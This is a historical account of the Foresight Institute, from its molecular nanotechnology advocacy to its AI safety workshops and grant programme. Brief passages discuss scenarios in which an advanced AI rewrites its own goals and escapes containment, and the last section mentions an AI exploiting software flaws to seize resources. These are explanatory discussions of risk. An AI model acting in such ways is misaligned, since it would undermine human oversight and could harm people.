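# The Foresight Institute: from molecular nanotechnology to AI safety funding

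## The founding of the institute and its campaign for molecular nanotechnology

The Foresight Institute is a small nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that gives grants, prizes and fellowships for work on new technologies. Today it funds research on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, alongside work on nanotechnology, longevity, neurotechnology and space. It started in 1986 with one subject, molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The institute credits itself with a conference that started a scientific field and with prizes that recognised scientists years before they won Nobel Prizes. Many chemists and physicists thought it was campaigning for a machine that was impossible, and that it mattered less as real work at the nanometre scale got going. Supporters and critics still use this disputed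 history to judge what the institute now does about AI.

### Assemblers and the case for preparing early

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, first published the idea of molecular nanotechnology in a scientific paper in 1981. He introduced it to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which also forecast advanced artificial intelligence. The central concept is the assembler, a molecular machine that would position reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. Living cells already contain a similar machine, the ribosome, which links amino acids into a protein in the order encoded by a strand of RNA. Drexler reasoned that since cells have a programmable machine for building proteins, engineers should eventually be able to make one that builds many other things.

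A single assembler would be useless for making anything large because it adds only a few atoms at a time, so Drexler proposed assemblers that copy themselves. Their number would double each round, exceeding a trillion after forty rounds, and they could then build whatever the user wanted. In *Report on Nanocon 1*, an account of an early nanotechnology meeting in Seattle, Cramer (1989) concluded that all manufacturing would become a matter of software. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) summarized Drexler's promise as an end to illness, poverty and pollution, with the technology arriving within a few decades.

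The same arithmetic frightened Drexler, because a machine that copies itself in a factory might also do so outside one. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a passage Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). People came to call this scenario grey goo. He also worried about deliberate weapons.

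Drexler, Christine Peterson (then his wife) and James Bennett founded the institute in 1986, when nobody could build an assembler. Many of its first members came from the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts. Their reasoning was roughly that people and nations compete and the technology would give a large advantage, so somebody would develop it whatever anyone else thought. The industrial revolution and the nuclear age had caught societies unprepared, but this time, as Cramer wrote, there were years or decades to think ahead.

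Drexler insisted that preparing for the technology was different from promoting it. "I have not advocated nanotechnology, I have advocated understanding it," he wrote in reply to Simson Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990). The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Drexler had sounded like an advocate the year before when, according to the Foresight Institute's retrospective *1989*, he opened the institute's first conference by warning that the United States "must join in or risk being left behind".

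### Two conferences, nine years apart

The conference took place on 27–29 October 1989, with about 150 invited participants. The organisers moved most of the sessions from Stanford University to a hotel in Palo Alto after the Loma Prieta earthquake struck ten days before the conference. The Foresight Institute's retrospective calls it the first comprehensive conference on nanotechnology, though two local study groups had held Nanocon 1 in Seattle eight months earlier, with Drexler as keynote speaker. Science fiction writers attended Nanocon 1, as did two researchers, Nadrian Seeman and Bruce Robinson, who were already building rigid structures out of DNA.

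The institute's newsletter, *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), lists seventeen talks, not counting the welcome and the panels. Eight covered laboratory research and existing devices, including talks by Tracy Handel of DuPont on protein design and John Foster of IBM on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which makes images of single atoms. Five dealt with consequences, from medical uses to economic effects, including one by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle on controlling self-replicating systems. Two concerned the future and the limits of computing, and Drexler gave the remaining two. MIT Technology Review later remarked that policy, social consequences, computation theory and Drexler's own ideas had filled more than half the programme, which is correct, since they accounted for nine of the seventeen talks.

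Participants seem to have enjoyed the meeting. The institute's newsletter printed both praise and complaints, which were about the rooms, the price and the temptation to overeat. It printed no objections to the science, so it is unclear whether anyone raised them on the evaluation forms.

By November 1998 the meeting had become mostly about nanoscience, research on materials and devices at the scale of nanometres, and few of the researchers had any interest in assemblers. About 300 people registered, including more than 120 from academic or government laboratories and roughly 40 from corporate research groups. Steven Chu, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics the year before, gave the keynote, and the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum. Drexler used his lunchtime speech to attack his critics, and the audience listened in polite silence. Reza Ghadiri, a biochemist who won one of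 the institute's own prizes that year, told MIT Technology Review that the talks now emphasised "things you can test". The chemist Richard Smalley, who had attended in 1995 and 1997, said that Drexler was "now almost a bystander", though his books had had a tremendous effect on the field.

The institute's ties to cryonics did not help its campaign, and many of the visiting researchers considered them a distraction at best. Merkle was a director of Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and Drexler sat on Alcor's scientific advisory board.

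### The prizes and the people who won them

The institute first awarded the Feynman Prize in 1993, naming it after the physicist Richard Feynman, who had suggested in a 1959 talk that people might one day arrange individual atoms. It awarded a second in 1995, and since 1997 it has given two a year, one for theory and one for experiment. The prizes are small ($5,000 each in 2010), and the institute said that year that they rewarded progress towards molecular manufacturing, another name for Drexler's technology.

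In *Socio/intellectual patterns in nanoscale research*, Marcovich and Shinn (2010) studied what the laureates of 1993 to 2007 worked on, which bears on whether they shared that goal. An earlier version of the study, Shinn and Marcovich's *Padrões sociointelectuais da pesquisa em nanoescala* (2009), describes the design in full. There were 46 winners, many of them members of teams. The researchers gathered data on 22 principal scientists and interviewed 12, along with Peterson.

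Most of the laureates interviewed had never associated themselves with the institute or with Drexler's vision, and many knew little about it or did not care. At least twelve of the 22 had doctorates in chemistry. Computer simulation was the most common technique, and from about 2002 a growing share of the winning work used biological materials such as DNA and proteins. Some laureates were openly impatient with mechanical language. James Gimzewski, a 1997 winner who had observed a so-called atomic wheel, insisted that it had almost nothing to do with a wheel and that such analogies hinder understanding. Seeman, the 1995 winner, agreed to call a moving piece of DNA a "robot arm" to get a paper into *Nature*, and told the story as a joke.

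The result rests on only twelve interviews, but it fits the prize's selection process, in which earlier laureates and other academics choose most of the winners. Shinn and Marcovich still judged Drexler's lobbying very important, though not decisive, for government support of nanoscale research. They also report that William Goddard, a later laureate, ran simulations in 1993 showing that Drexler's machine designs were mechanically conceivable, once he had corrected certain errors in them.

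In its announcement *Feynman Prizes Winners 2025* (2025), the institute claims "a strong track record of anticipating future Nobel laureates" and accurately cites two winners who later received a Nobel for the same work. Fraser Stoddart won the experimental prize in 2007 for molecular machines and shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry for them. David Baker shared the 2004 theory prize with Brian Kuhlman for software that designs proteins, and received a share of the 2024 Nobel for computational protein design. Two out of 46 is a respectable record for a small prize, but it doesn't make the prize a reliable predictor of Nobels. The 2025 experimental prize went to Ben Feringa, who had already shared the 2016 Nobel with Stoddart.

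Neither Stoddart nor Baker built an assembler, but Baker's success supports Drexler's proposal, in his 1981 paper, to use designed proteins as a material for molecular machinery.

A separate award comes much closer to the original aim. In November 1995 the institute offered a $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, with most of the money from the entrepreneur James Von Ehr and the venture capitalist Marc Arnold. Freitas and Merkle give the rules. A winner must build both of two devices:

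- a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side, moves to any directed sequence of positions within a 50-nanometre cube, is accurate to 0.1 nanometre (about the width of an atom), and makes at least 1,000 such movements a second for a full minute;
- a computing device that fits inside a 50-nanometre cube and correctly adds any two 8-bit binary numbers.

The judges also want 32 copies of each device, so that they can test some to destruction. The arm need not copy itself. The logic of an 8-bit adder is simple, requiring fewer than a hundred gates, and all the difficulty lies in the size and precision. New Electronics reported in *Will the Feynman Grand Prize be won after 20 years?* that the money was still unclaimed about twenty years after the offer. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had produced a design relevant to the adder but had not yet made the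 device.

### The argument with the chemists

Scientific criticism of assemblers began soon after the institute was founded. In the summer of 1990, Garfinkel, a journalist with a chemistry degree from MIT, made the case against them in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. His main complaint was that Drexler treated atoms like the balls and sticks of a model kit, whereas real molecules vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that everything vibrates and bends and machines still work, and he had calculated the effects of heat on his own designs.

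Garfinkel then asked how a robot arm would let go of an atom. A lone atom sticks to whatever it touches, and pulling it off might take more energy than the machine has. Drexler admitted that his language had sometimes suggested building with single atoms. He said an assembler would instead use specialised tools, each carrying a small reactive group, and the reaction would leave one or several atoms on the workpiece.

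The machine would also need a way to get the right molecules. Cells rely on diffusion, in which molecules move at random until the right ones meet. Drexler accepted diffusion only for the first step. Binding sites like those in proteins would pick raw materials out of a solution and load them onto something like a conveyor belt, and after that the machine would control every position. Chemists also doubted that some of the structures he had drawn could exist. He replied that the unstable ring in question destroys itself by reacting with others of its kind, which it would never meet inside a machine that holds each part in place.

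Garfinkel was not persuaded. He wrote that chemistry depends on how electrons move and that in biology nearly every fragment needs its own special tool, so he doubted that a limited set of tools could build a wide range of products. He also thought the argument was unlikely to end, because nobody can prove that something cannot exist, and if he refuted one design Drexler could always offer another arrangement of atoms. Drexler held that engineers may properly study machines they cannot yet build, as the British Interplanetary Society had done in the 1930s with rockets to the Moon. Both points seem right. So Garfinkel criticized particular designs, Drexler defended them with calculations, and no experiment could decide between them.

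In September 2001, Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work. Each atom in a chemical reaction responds to all the atoms around it, he wrote, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once. That would take many tiny manipulators, and there would not be room for them all because they are themselves made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also revived an objection from eleven years earlier, that the manipulator's atoms would cling to the atom being moved, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem. He described both problems as fundamental.

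Drexler and several colleagues, including Merkle, replied the same year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two partners, and that a machine can fix one to a surface and hold the other on a single tip. They accepted that some reactions have the sticking problem but argued that this does not mean all do. Their best argument was that the ribosome builds proteins to a precise plan, which it could not do if the two finger problems were fundamental.

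The last exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now agreed that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that the enzymes we know of work in water, and that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of what modern technology uses. He asked what chemistry would do the same job without water. Drexler replied that the proposals in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) rely on mechanical positioning and need no enzymes or solvents. Smalley accused him of living in "a pretend world" and said that pushing molecules together in this way would mostly produce the wrong product.

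The exchange settled less than either man claimed. Smalley's general proof of impossibility failed because the ribosome is a counterexample, as he more or less conceded. Drexler showed that his proposals did not need the "fingers" Smalley had attacked. But neither man settled the main question, which was whether dry, mechanical positioning can carry out a wide enough range of reactions to make useful things. Drexler thought it could, based on his calculations, while Smalley's experience with real reactions led him to disagree.

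President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with a budget of about $200 million, which had grown to nearly $1.5 billion by the time Shinn and Marcovich wrote in 2009. Most of the money went to materials science and nanoscale devices, in line with Smalley's views. Drexler complained in 2003 that a "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had held back American progress. Smalley's article can't fully explain how the money was spent, since the programme began before he published it and the researchers at the 1998 conference had already shown what kind of work interested them.

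### Rules for machines that did not exist

Meanwhile, the institute was writing safety rules for self-replicating machines. Twelve people, including all three founders, met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and agreed on a draft. They modeled it on the guidelines biologists had adopted in the 1970s for work on recombinant DNA, a technique that, unlike self-replicating machines, was already in use. In April 2000, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, a speaker at the 1989 conference, gave the public a reason to care about the issue when he warned about self-replicating technologies in *Wired*. The next month, Joy joined a session on the draft and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

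The version of the guidelines that the Foresight Institute released in June 2000 begins by stating that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To prevent this, the guidelines say a device should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or need instructions broadcast from outside, so that it stops working if it escapes. It should also encrypt its own blueprint, so that a single copying error scrambles the whole plan and no working mutant results. In living things, a copying error often leaves an organism that still works, and evolution can build on it. The guidelines also discourage evolution inside manufacturing systems generally and call for audit trails.

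The group was more cautious about politics and endorsed no treaty, arguing that a ban that worked 99.99% of the time would leave the technology to whoever ignored the ban. It preferred self-regulation, with insurance discounts for firms that complied, and wanted to limit access to the underlying development technology, where possible, to those who had accepted the rules.

The guidelines have few known uses. Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, endorsed their principles in June 2000, but it had close ties to the people who wrote them. Its owner was Von Ehr, the Grand Prize donor, and its employees included Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had both helped draft the guidelines. The guidelines came closer to influencing law in 2003. Peterson testified to the House science committee, and Freitas and Merkle report that the guidelines then shaped an amendment to the nanotechnology bill.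 The amendment called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, encryption, and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The final law dropped these topics and called only for a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly", a phrase that also covers ordinary chemistry, could make materials and devices.

By September 2004 Neil Jacobstein, one of the twelve at Monterey, had rewritten the rules as scorecards for self-assessment. In the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein admitted in it that talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing does not need free-standing, self-copying assemblers, since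 specialised machines fixed in a factory could do the work. If so, a sensible manufacturer would have no reason to build such assemblers, the most frightening machines in *Engines of Creation*, and the remaining danger was that someone would build them as weapons.

### New names and a departure

In May 2005 the institute renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute. By then it was paying more attention to nanotechnology as others practised it. That July it joined the American advisory group to the international standards committee on nanotechnology, according to the institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*. The 2006 guidelines discuss the health risks of inhaled nanoparticles before replicators. In 2009 the institute returned to its old name.

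Drexler's departure is harder to date. He was still chairman in November 1998, and he took part in the Monterey workshop three months later. Jacobstein thanks him for comments on drafts of the guidelines in 2004 and 2005, but he could have given those as an outsider. Peterson stayed. She was president in 2003 and was running the Feynman Prizes when Shinn interviewed her in February 2008.

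## Artificial intelligence in the institute's ideas and circles before 2015

Artificial intelligence was part of the institute's thinking from the start, mainly as a tool for developing nanotechnology. Drexler covered the subject in "Thinking Machines", a chapter of *Engines of Creation*, and returned to it in "Engines of Destruction", the chapter on what could go wrong.

### Engines of design

A machine that can put atoms wherever its user wants still needs a design, and a large product specified atom by atom would have far more parts than any team of engineers could plan. Drexler therefore proposed to automate the planning. He distinguished "technical" AI, which would do engineering and science, from "social" AI, which would converse as a person does, and his argument needed only the technical kind. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that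 had designed fleets for a war game and beaten human players with them. According to the Foresight Institute's history of its first three decades, Drexler left open whether machines could be conscious.

Drexler thought assemblers would in turn help AI by building much faster computers. A nerve impulse travels at about 100 metres a second and an electrical signal roughly a million times faster, so he estimated that an electronic device organised like a brain might think a million times as fast. At that rate, a year of engineering thought would take about half a minute. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made the same connection in his foreword, reprinted in Drexler's *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). He imagined intelligent machines made of trillions of tiny processors working in parallel.

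The two technologies would therefore speed each other up, because better design software would bring assemblers sooner and assemblers would build the computers to run better design software. The argument is weakest on software, since a million-fold increase in speed helps only if somebody has already written a program that can do engineering, and comparing signal speeds does not show when that will happen. Drexler largely conceded this in a letter he added to the 2006 edition, writing that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas".

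In the chapter on dangers, Drexler described thinking machines, like assemblers, as a basic threat to people and to life on Earth, because machines were improving much faster than living things. Much of his worry was about who would control them. He thought the first state to have both technologies could quickly design and build an overwhelming arsenal. He also feared what a totalitarian state would do once it no longer needed people to do its work. The Foresight Institute later selected precautions from the book, including sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, factories limited to approved products, and open development by a large consortium, but these suit nanotechnology better than thinking machines.

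### What the early newsletters covered

Minsky was one of four advisers to the institute by October 1988, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988). The issue opens with a plan to freeze tissue from endangered species so that future technology could restore the species. It also covers hypertext publishing, the preservation of people at low temperatures, and a ten-week course that Drexler taught to about fifty students at Stanford. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who later helped draft the safety guidelines, gave a talk that June on "agoric" systems, in which programs trade computing resources in a market.

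The hypertext work followed from the institute's purpose, though it now looks unrelated to the rest of what the institute did. Drexler wanted readers of a controversial document to see the best criticisms of it immediately, so that the public could judge technical disputes before the technology arrived.

The article closest to AI was by Ralph Merkle, who asked how many bytes a human memory holds. John von Neumann had once estimated 10²⁰ bits by counting all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, which is almost certainly too many. Other estimates counted synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and allowed a few bits for each, but nobody knew how many synapses store memories. Merkle preferred the work of Thomas Landauer at Bell Communications Research, who ignored the brain's structure and treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. Landauer used experiments in which people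 read text, looked at pictures or heard music and later answered questions about them. He compared their answers with those of people who had never seen or heard the material. From the difference, he estimated that people retain about two bits a second, or a little over a billion bits in a lifetime, a few hundred megabytes. If that is right, storage would not be the obstacle to a machine that knows as much as a person, though this would not explain how a machine could use what it knew.

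The same issue announced "AI Directions" for the next one, but AI usually came up because of its relevance to nanotechnology. For example, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 10* (1990) reported Japan's plans for a "Sixth Generation" computer project, which would draw on AI and neuroscience, and remarked that the work on simulation and robot control should be useful in molecular manufacturing.

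The institute's later history describes the two central capabilities in the institute's founding vision as nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It also says that the institute's primary concern has always been atomically precise manufacturing, which fits the newsletters better.

### The Extropians and the market of 1994

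The front page of the November 1990 issue also carried the start of a proposal by Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research and later became an economist. He wanted people to bet on scientific and technological questions. A trader buys a coupon that pays 100 if a claim turns out true and nothing if it doesn't. If someone will pay 52 for the coupon and nobody will sell it for less than 55, the prices imply a probability between 52% and 55%. Hanson hoped this would force both visionaries and their critics to state how confident they really were.

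In 1992 Robin Hanson published a version of the idea in *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that Max More and Tom Morrow had started in the late 1980s. His list of publications shows that he appeared in both the Extropians' and the Foresight Institute's periodicals within two years, and he is the clearest case of overlap between the two groups.

The institute has credited itself with running an early prediction market in 1994, but other people ran it. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a 1995 account in the archive of an Austrian arts prize, describes the market's origins. David McFadzean, a subscriber to *Extropy*, showed Hanson's article to a discussion group that met in a bar at the University of Calgary. Two members of the group, Sean Morgan and Mark James, built a website where people could bet play money. Both worked at the Alberta Research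 Council, but the site was not an official project there. They announced a test version to the Extropians' email list on 23 September 1994, and by April 1995 the game had more than 600 users. Foresight has no part in this account. Hanson's web page, *Idea Futures*, also credits Morgan with starting the game.

The Times of India's *Idea Futures* (1998) differs on one point, reporting that the council agreed to fund the project in 1993. The 1995 account is probably more reliable because it is much more detailed and was written closer to the events. The institute has no role in either account. The newspaper also reports that the game changed its name to "The Foresight Exchange" in autumn 1996, which is a likely source of the confusion.

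The institute got its own market in 1999, at the annual gathering of its Senior Associates, members who had pledged five years of support. This one used small amounts of real money. Hanson and Ken Kittlitz, who had belonged to the Calgary group, were there to help traders in 2000. According to the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), that year's meeting added $1,300 and two new claims, both from an evening discussion of AI. Traders gave a 52–55% chance that the first intelligence in a computer would be an "upload", a copy made by reading the structure of a particular brain. They hardly agreed on whether anyone would manage an upload before 2030, with odds of 20–60%.

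Betting was busiest on the institute's own Grand Prize for a working nanoscale arm and computer. One participant, sure that somebody would win it by 2015, bought every coupon offered below 90, and others then brought the price back down to 40–50. The prize was still unclaimed after 2015, so even the doubters had been too optimistic. Only the institute's committed supporters could trade, so the market was unlikely to correct an optimism they all shared.

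The institute's contribution was to print Hanson's proposal in 1990 and run a small market in 1999. It can claim an early interest in prediction markets, but not credit for the 1994 market.

Other ties to the Extropians were looser. A Foresight Institute (1998) list of events mentions that "quite a few" of the institute's members and Senior Associates, whom it does not name, spoke at EXTRO 3, the Extropians' conference in San Jose in August 1997. It describes nanotechnology and AI as the conference's highlights. Greg Burch, an officer of the Extropy Institute, took part in the 1999 workshop in Monterey that drafted the nanotechnology guidelines, alongside Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and Miller. Speaking at a conference or attending the same workshop shows that people knew one another and had similar interests. It does not make those four Extropians, and it is a much weaker tie than running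 an organisation together.

In August 1997 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, told the Extropians' list that he found it "very dubious" to assume that the first power with nanotechnology would not take over the world. Mark Grant (1997) replied with spoof messages dated 1937 and 1337 that made the same prediction about nuclear weapons and gunpowder.

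### The 1997 conference and the term "AGI"

Three months later, the physicist Mark Gubrud took up the same question at a Foresight conference. His paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is relevant to the institute's claim to have hosted the first serious discussion of AGI in 1997. It used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" years before the phrase became common, to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in almost any industrial or military task.

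In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a military stalemate, and that self-replicating factories or fully automated military production would end it. Either would let a country multiply its arsenal quickly and cheaply, so two roughly equal rivals would each be afraid of starting their buildup second. Once both had large forces close to each other at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage. Unlike Bostrom, Gubrud thought it unlikely that any country would get a decisive lead. He expected several to develop the technology at about the same time, which he considered dangerous in its own way, and he concluded that the world would eventually need an integrated system of international security.

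Gubrud's argument is serious, and AI matters to it, though he gave more space to nanotechnology. But it was not the first serious discussion of machines with general intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines than people can, and Drexler's own book covered the subject in 1986. The claim also conflicts with the institute's other recollections. According to its post *Nanotech and AI*, from about 2009, people at its meetings had debated which technology would come first since the 1989 conference. The evidence is limited to one contribution, which Gubrud's abstract describes as a poster and the full paper as a talk. The institute could safely claim only that its conference hosted one of the earliest known uses of the term.

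### "Confronting Singularity" and the Singularity Institute

By 2000 the danger from AI was a separate topic on the institute's agenda. The institute called its May gathering in Palo Alto "Confronting Singularity", after the idea that machines more intelligent than people will make progress too fast for anyone to predict. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists dozens of planned topics. At least three were about AI, and others included life extension, patents and wireless networks in Tonga.

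Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, was to lead a session called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". He asked participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and likely within 5 to 30 years. He reasoned that such a system could redesign itself better than people could and rewrite its own main goals, so it was "hard to see how we could possibly contain, control, or outsmart it". His only suggestion was to approach the problem through philosophy and psychology, asking what values a rational machine would arrive at and whether emotional structures deep in its design would end up steering it.

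J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who later became the institute's president, planned a session on machine ethics. He thought that fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would fail as tax laws do, because clever agents find loopholes. He wanted machines to act morally because they understood why it was right. He also admitted that ethics is hard to program because moral philosophers cannot agree on what it is. Hall had no method that anyone could test, but AI safety researchers still work on the questions he was asking.

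That same month the institute started a blog, Nanodot. According to the Foresight Institute's history, the first post announced version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long document by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, on how to build a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Later in 2000 he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to pursue the project. Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. In May 2000 he was still trying to build such an AI, so the post is evidence that Foresight noticed him early, but not that it shared his later fears.

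The two organisations stayed close, and Peterson became an adviser to the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, reportedly met Yudkowsky through a Foresight event. The meeting has no firm date, but the story is plausible because people around Thiel were already in Foresight's circle. Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, was scheduled to lead a session on encrypted private currency at a Foresight event in May 2000.

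In February 2006 Thiel offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 to match other people's donations. That May he, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Peterson appeared at its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. If the report of the meeting is right, Foresight made a valuable introduction, which is a much smaller role than funding or directing the Singularity Institute's work.

### Nanotechnology and AGI on one programme

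Foresight's most explicit attempt to join its two subjects came in January 2010, when Hall was president. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight 2010* announced a conference on the "synergy" of molecular manufacturing and AGI. The common theme was "autogenous" systems, which can build or improve themselves, "from nanofactories to self-improving AIs". *Engines of Creation* had described the same loop twenty-four years earlier, and neither half of it had yet been built.

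The institute did not follow it up for some time. It held a reunion conference in 2011, one on atomic precision in 2013 and another on integrating nanoscale devices in February 2014. That September it began a series of small workshops, the first on programmable matter for energy.

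## AI safety workshops and grants since 2016

In October 2016 the Foresight Institute (2016) told about 14,000 subscribers that its newsletter had "mainly featured Nanotech News" and would probably look very different from then on. The issue opened with a workshop on AI for scientific progress that had just ended in Palo Alto. Feynman Prize winners and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel attended. The workshop was still about nanotechnology, and its goal was to apply advanced computer science to the problem of atomic precision, a use of AI that Drexler had proposed thirty years earlier.

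The turn towards AI safety is better dated to August 2017, when the institute held a one-day meeting in San Francisco on AGI itself. The organisers had noticed that some researchers now expected AGI sooner than before. Only three of the 22 participants came from Foresight. Others came from OpenAI, Google Brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Allison Duettmann, who had joined Foresight in 2015, wrote the report and has hosted a meeting on AI strategy every year since.

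### From timelines to coordination

Duettmann (2017) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence* that participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of zero came from people who thought that civilisation as a whole, or some primitive system, already counted as AGI. Many participants gave substantial weight to AGI arriving within 25 years, and the group took seriously the chance that it would arrive in 5 to 10 years, between 2022 and 2027.

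Duettmann put little trust in these numbers, because experts have the same biases as other people when they predict new things, and in a small community one person's opinion can spread until it looks like several independent ones. The report also discusses what kind of problem AGI might be. Quantum gravity needs an insight, which could come at any time. Building a cell from scratch is well understood but so laborious that it will take many decades, while quantum computers might arrive through steady improvement of existing techniques. Duettmann wrote that researchers had usually thought AI combined the difficulties of quantum gravity and cell-building, but were starting to find it more like quantum computing.

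The participants disagreed about whether to speed AGI up or delay it. One argument for speed was that computers keep getting more powerful, so an AGI built later could improve itself faster and leave people less time to step in. Another was that the world is in danger as long as anyone able to build an AGI can release it, and that a careful group might end this period by building a limited system first. This second plan would be hard to carry out, because the group would have to get a dangerous technology right on the first attempt.

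In 2018 about fifty people met to discuss how governments, armed forces and companies might avoid a race. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2018) argued, in another report titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, that coordination should come first because it would buy time to solve the ethical and technical problems. They recommended that rivals start by cooperating on lower-stakes matters, that governments disclose the software flaws they discover, and that more people use seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its correctness. Other recommendations, such as creating "cultural memes that support successful coordination", were too vague to act on. The report's claim that the meeting was a useful exercise in coordination is more plausible, given who attended. A third meeting in 2019 was also about cooperation, and from 2020 the series focused more on computer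 security and cryptography.

### The case for many AIs in "Gaming the Future"

Duettmann, Peterson and Mark Miller explain the reasoning behind this interest in security in their book *Gaming the Future* (2022). The book builds on an idea, which Duettmann attributed to the three of them in 2017, that the relevant superintelligence is civilisation as a whole, made up of human and machine intelligences.

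People in a civilisation want different and often incompatible things, but they cooperate because property, contracts and trade let them gain from each other without first agreeing about values. The book proposes bringing AI systems into this arrangement as participants. Much other work on AI safety tries to give a powerful system the right goals. Under this proposal, the goals matter less, provided that neither AI systems nor their owners can take what they want by force or fraud and all have to bargain for it. Secure software and cryptography would do for machines some of what courts and police do for people. Because power stays divided, participants can still correct each other's mistakes.

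This plan avoids having to program ethics into a machine, a problem Hall had left unsolved in 2000. But it works only while the balance of power lasts, and that is a large assumption if one AI system can become much more capable than the rest.

### The grant programme

The institute launched its first grant programme in August 2023 to fund AI safety work. It chose three fields it considered neglected: computer security, neurotechnology (including whole brain emulation), and cooperation among many AI systems. In November 2024 it added a fourth, automating research and forecasting.

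The Foresight Institute's rules, set out in *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), exclude general research on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend) because many other funders already concentrate on it. Staff first check that a proposal fits one of the four fields, then pass the good ones to technical advisers, and may interview the applicant for 15 minutes. Applicants get a decision 8 to 12 weeks after the deadline. The main criterion is how far a project could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Reviewers also ask whether the team is capable and whether the work can produce something within one to three years, since the institute expects AGI soon. The rules also encourage speculative, high-risk projects, though it must be hard to find many that can promise concrete milestones by a fixed date.

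Three months after the launch, the Foresight Institute had received more than eighty applications and made three grants (Foresight Institute, 2023). Its *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) describes two of the earliest grants. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö received $52,682 for Aintelope, a project that models human emotions in several cooperating AI agents to study how values form. They later built a framework of standard tests for how AI agents behave together in simulated games.

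Keenan Pepper received $70,000, partly to test a theoretical result on real neural networks. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Theorists had shown that two programs that can inspect each other's code can cooperate safely if each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will. They wrote those programs by hand in formal logic. Pepper planned to test whether transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, could be trained to do the same. This was a good use of a small grant because a failure would also have been informative. Nobody can simply read off what a trained network will do, as they can with a short logical formula.

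Foresight later also funded established organisations. Its 2024 tax return, copied in Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, lists $107,110 for FAR AI, which does AI safety research, and $70,000 for MATS Research, which trains people to enter the field. It gives the purpose of both only as "research grant".

### How the funded work could reduce risk

Advanced AI systems are software running on computers with many flaws. A thief could exploit these flaws to copy a system, an intruder could use them to change its instructions, and the system itself could use them to seize resources. The institute therefore wants tools that automatically find weaknesses before attackers do, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. It also funds cryptography that could let rival developers check whether they are all keeping an agreement, without revealing their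 secrets.

Security mainly stops those who lack permission. If a company gives an AI agent access to its email, code and bank account, the agent can do a lot of harm without breaking into anything. Attackers can also use tools that find security flaws. Better security seems worth having under almost any theory of AI risk, but it does little to make the AI behave well.

Whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, is a much more speculative approach. In an appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the Foresight Institute suggested that such software might share human values simply because it came from a human brain. Its *November 2024 newsletter* (2024) calls emulations "interpretable alternatives to AGI". If they were developed early enough, people could use them for work that would otherwise go to less predictable AI.

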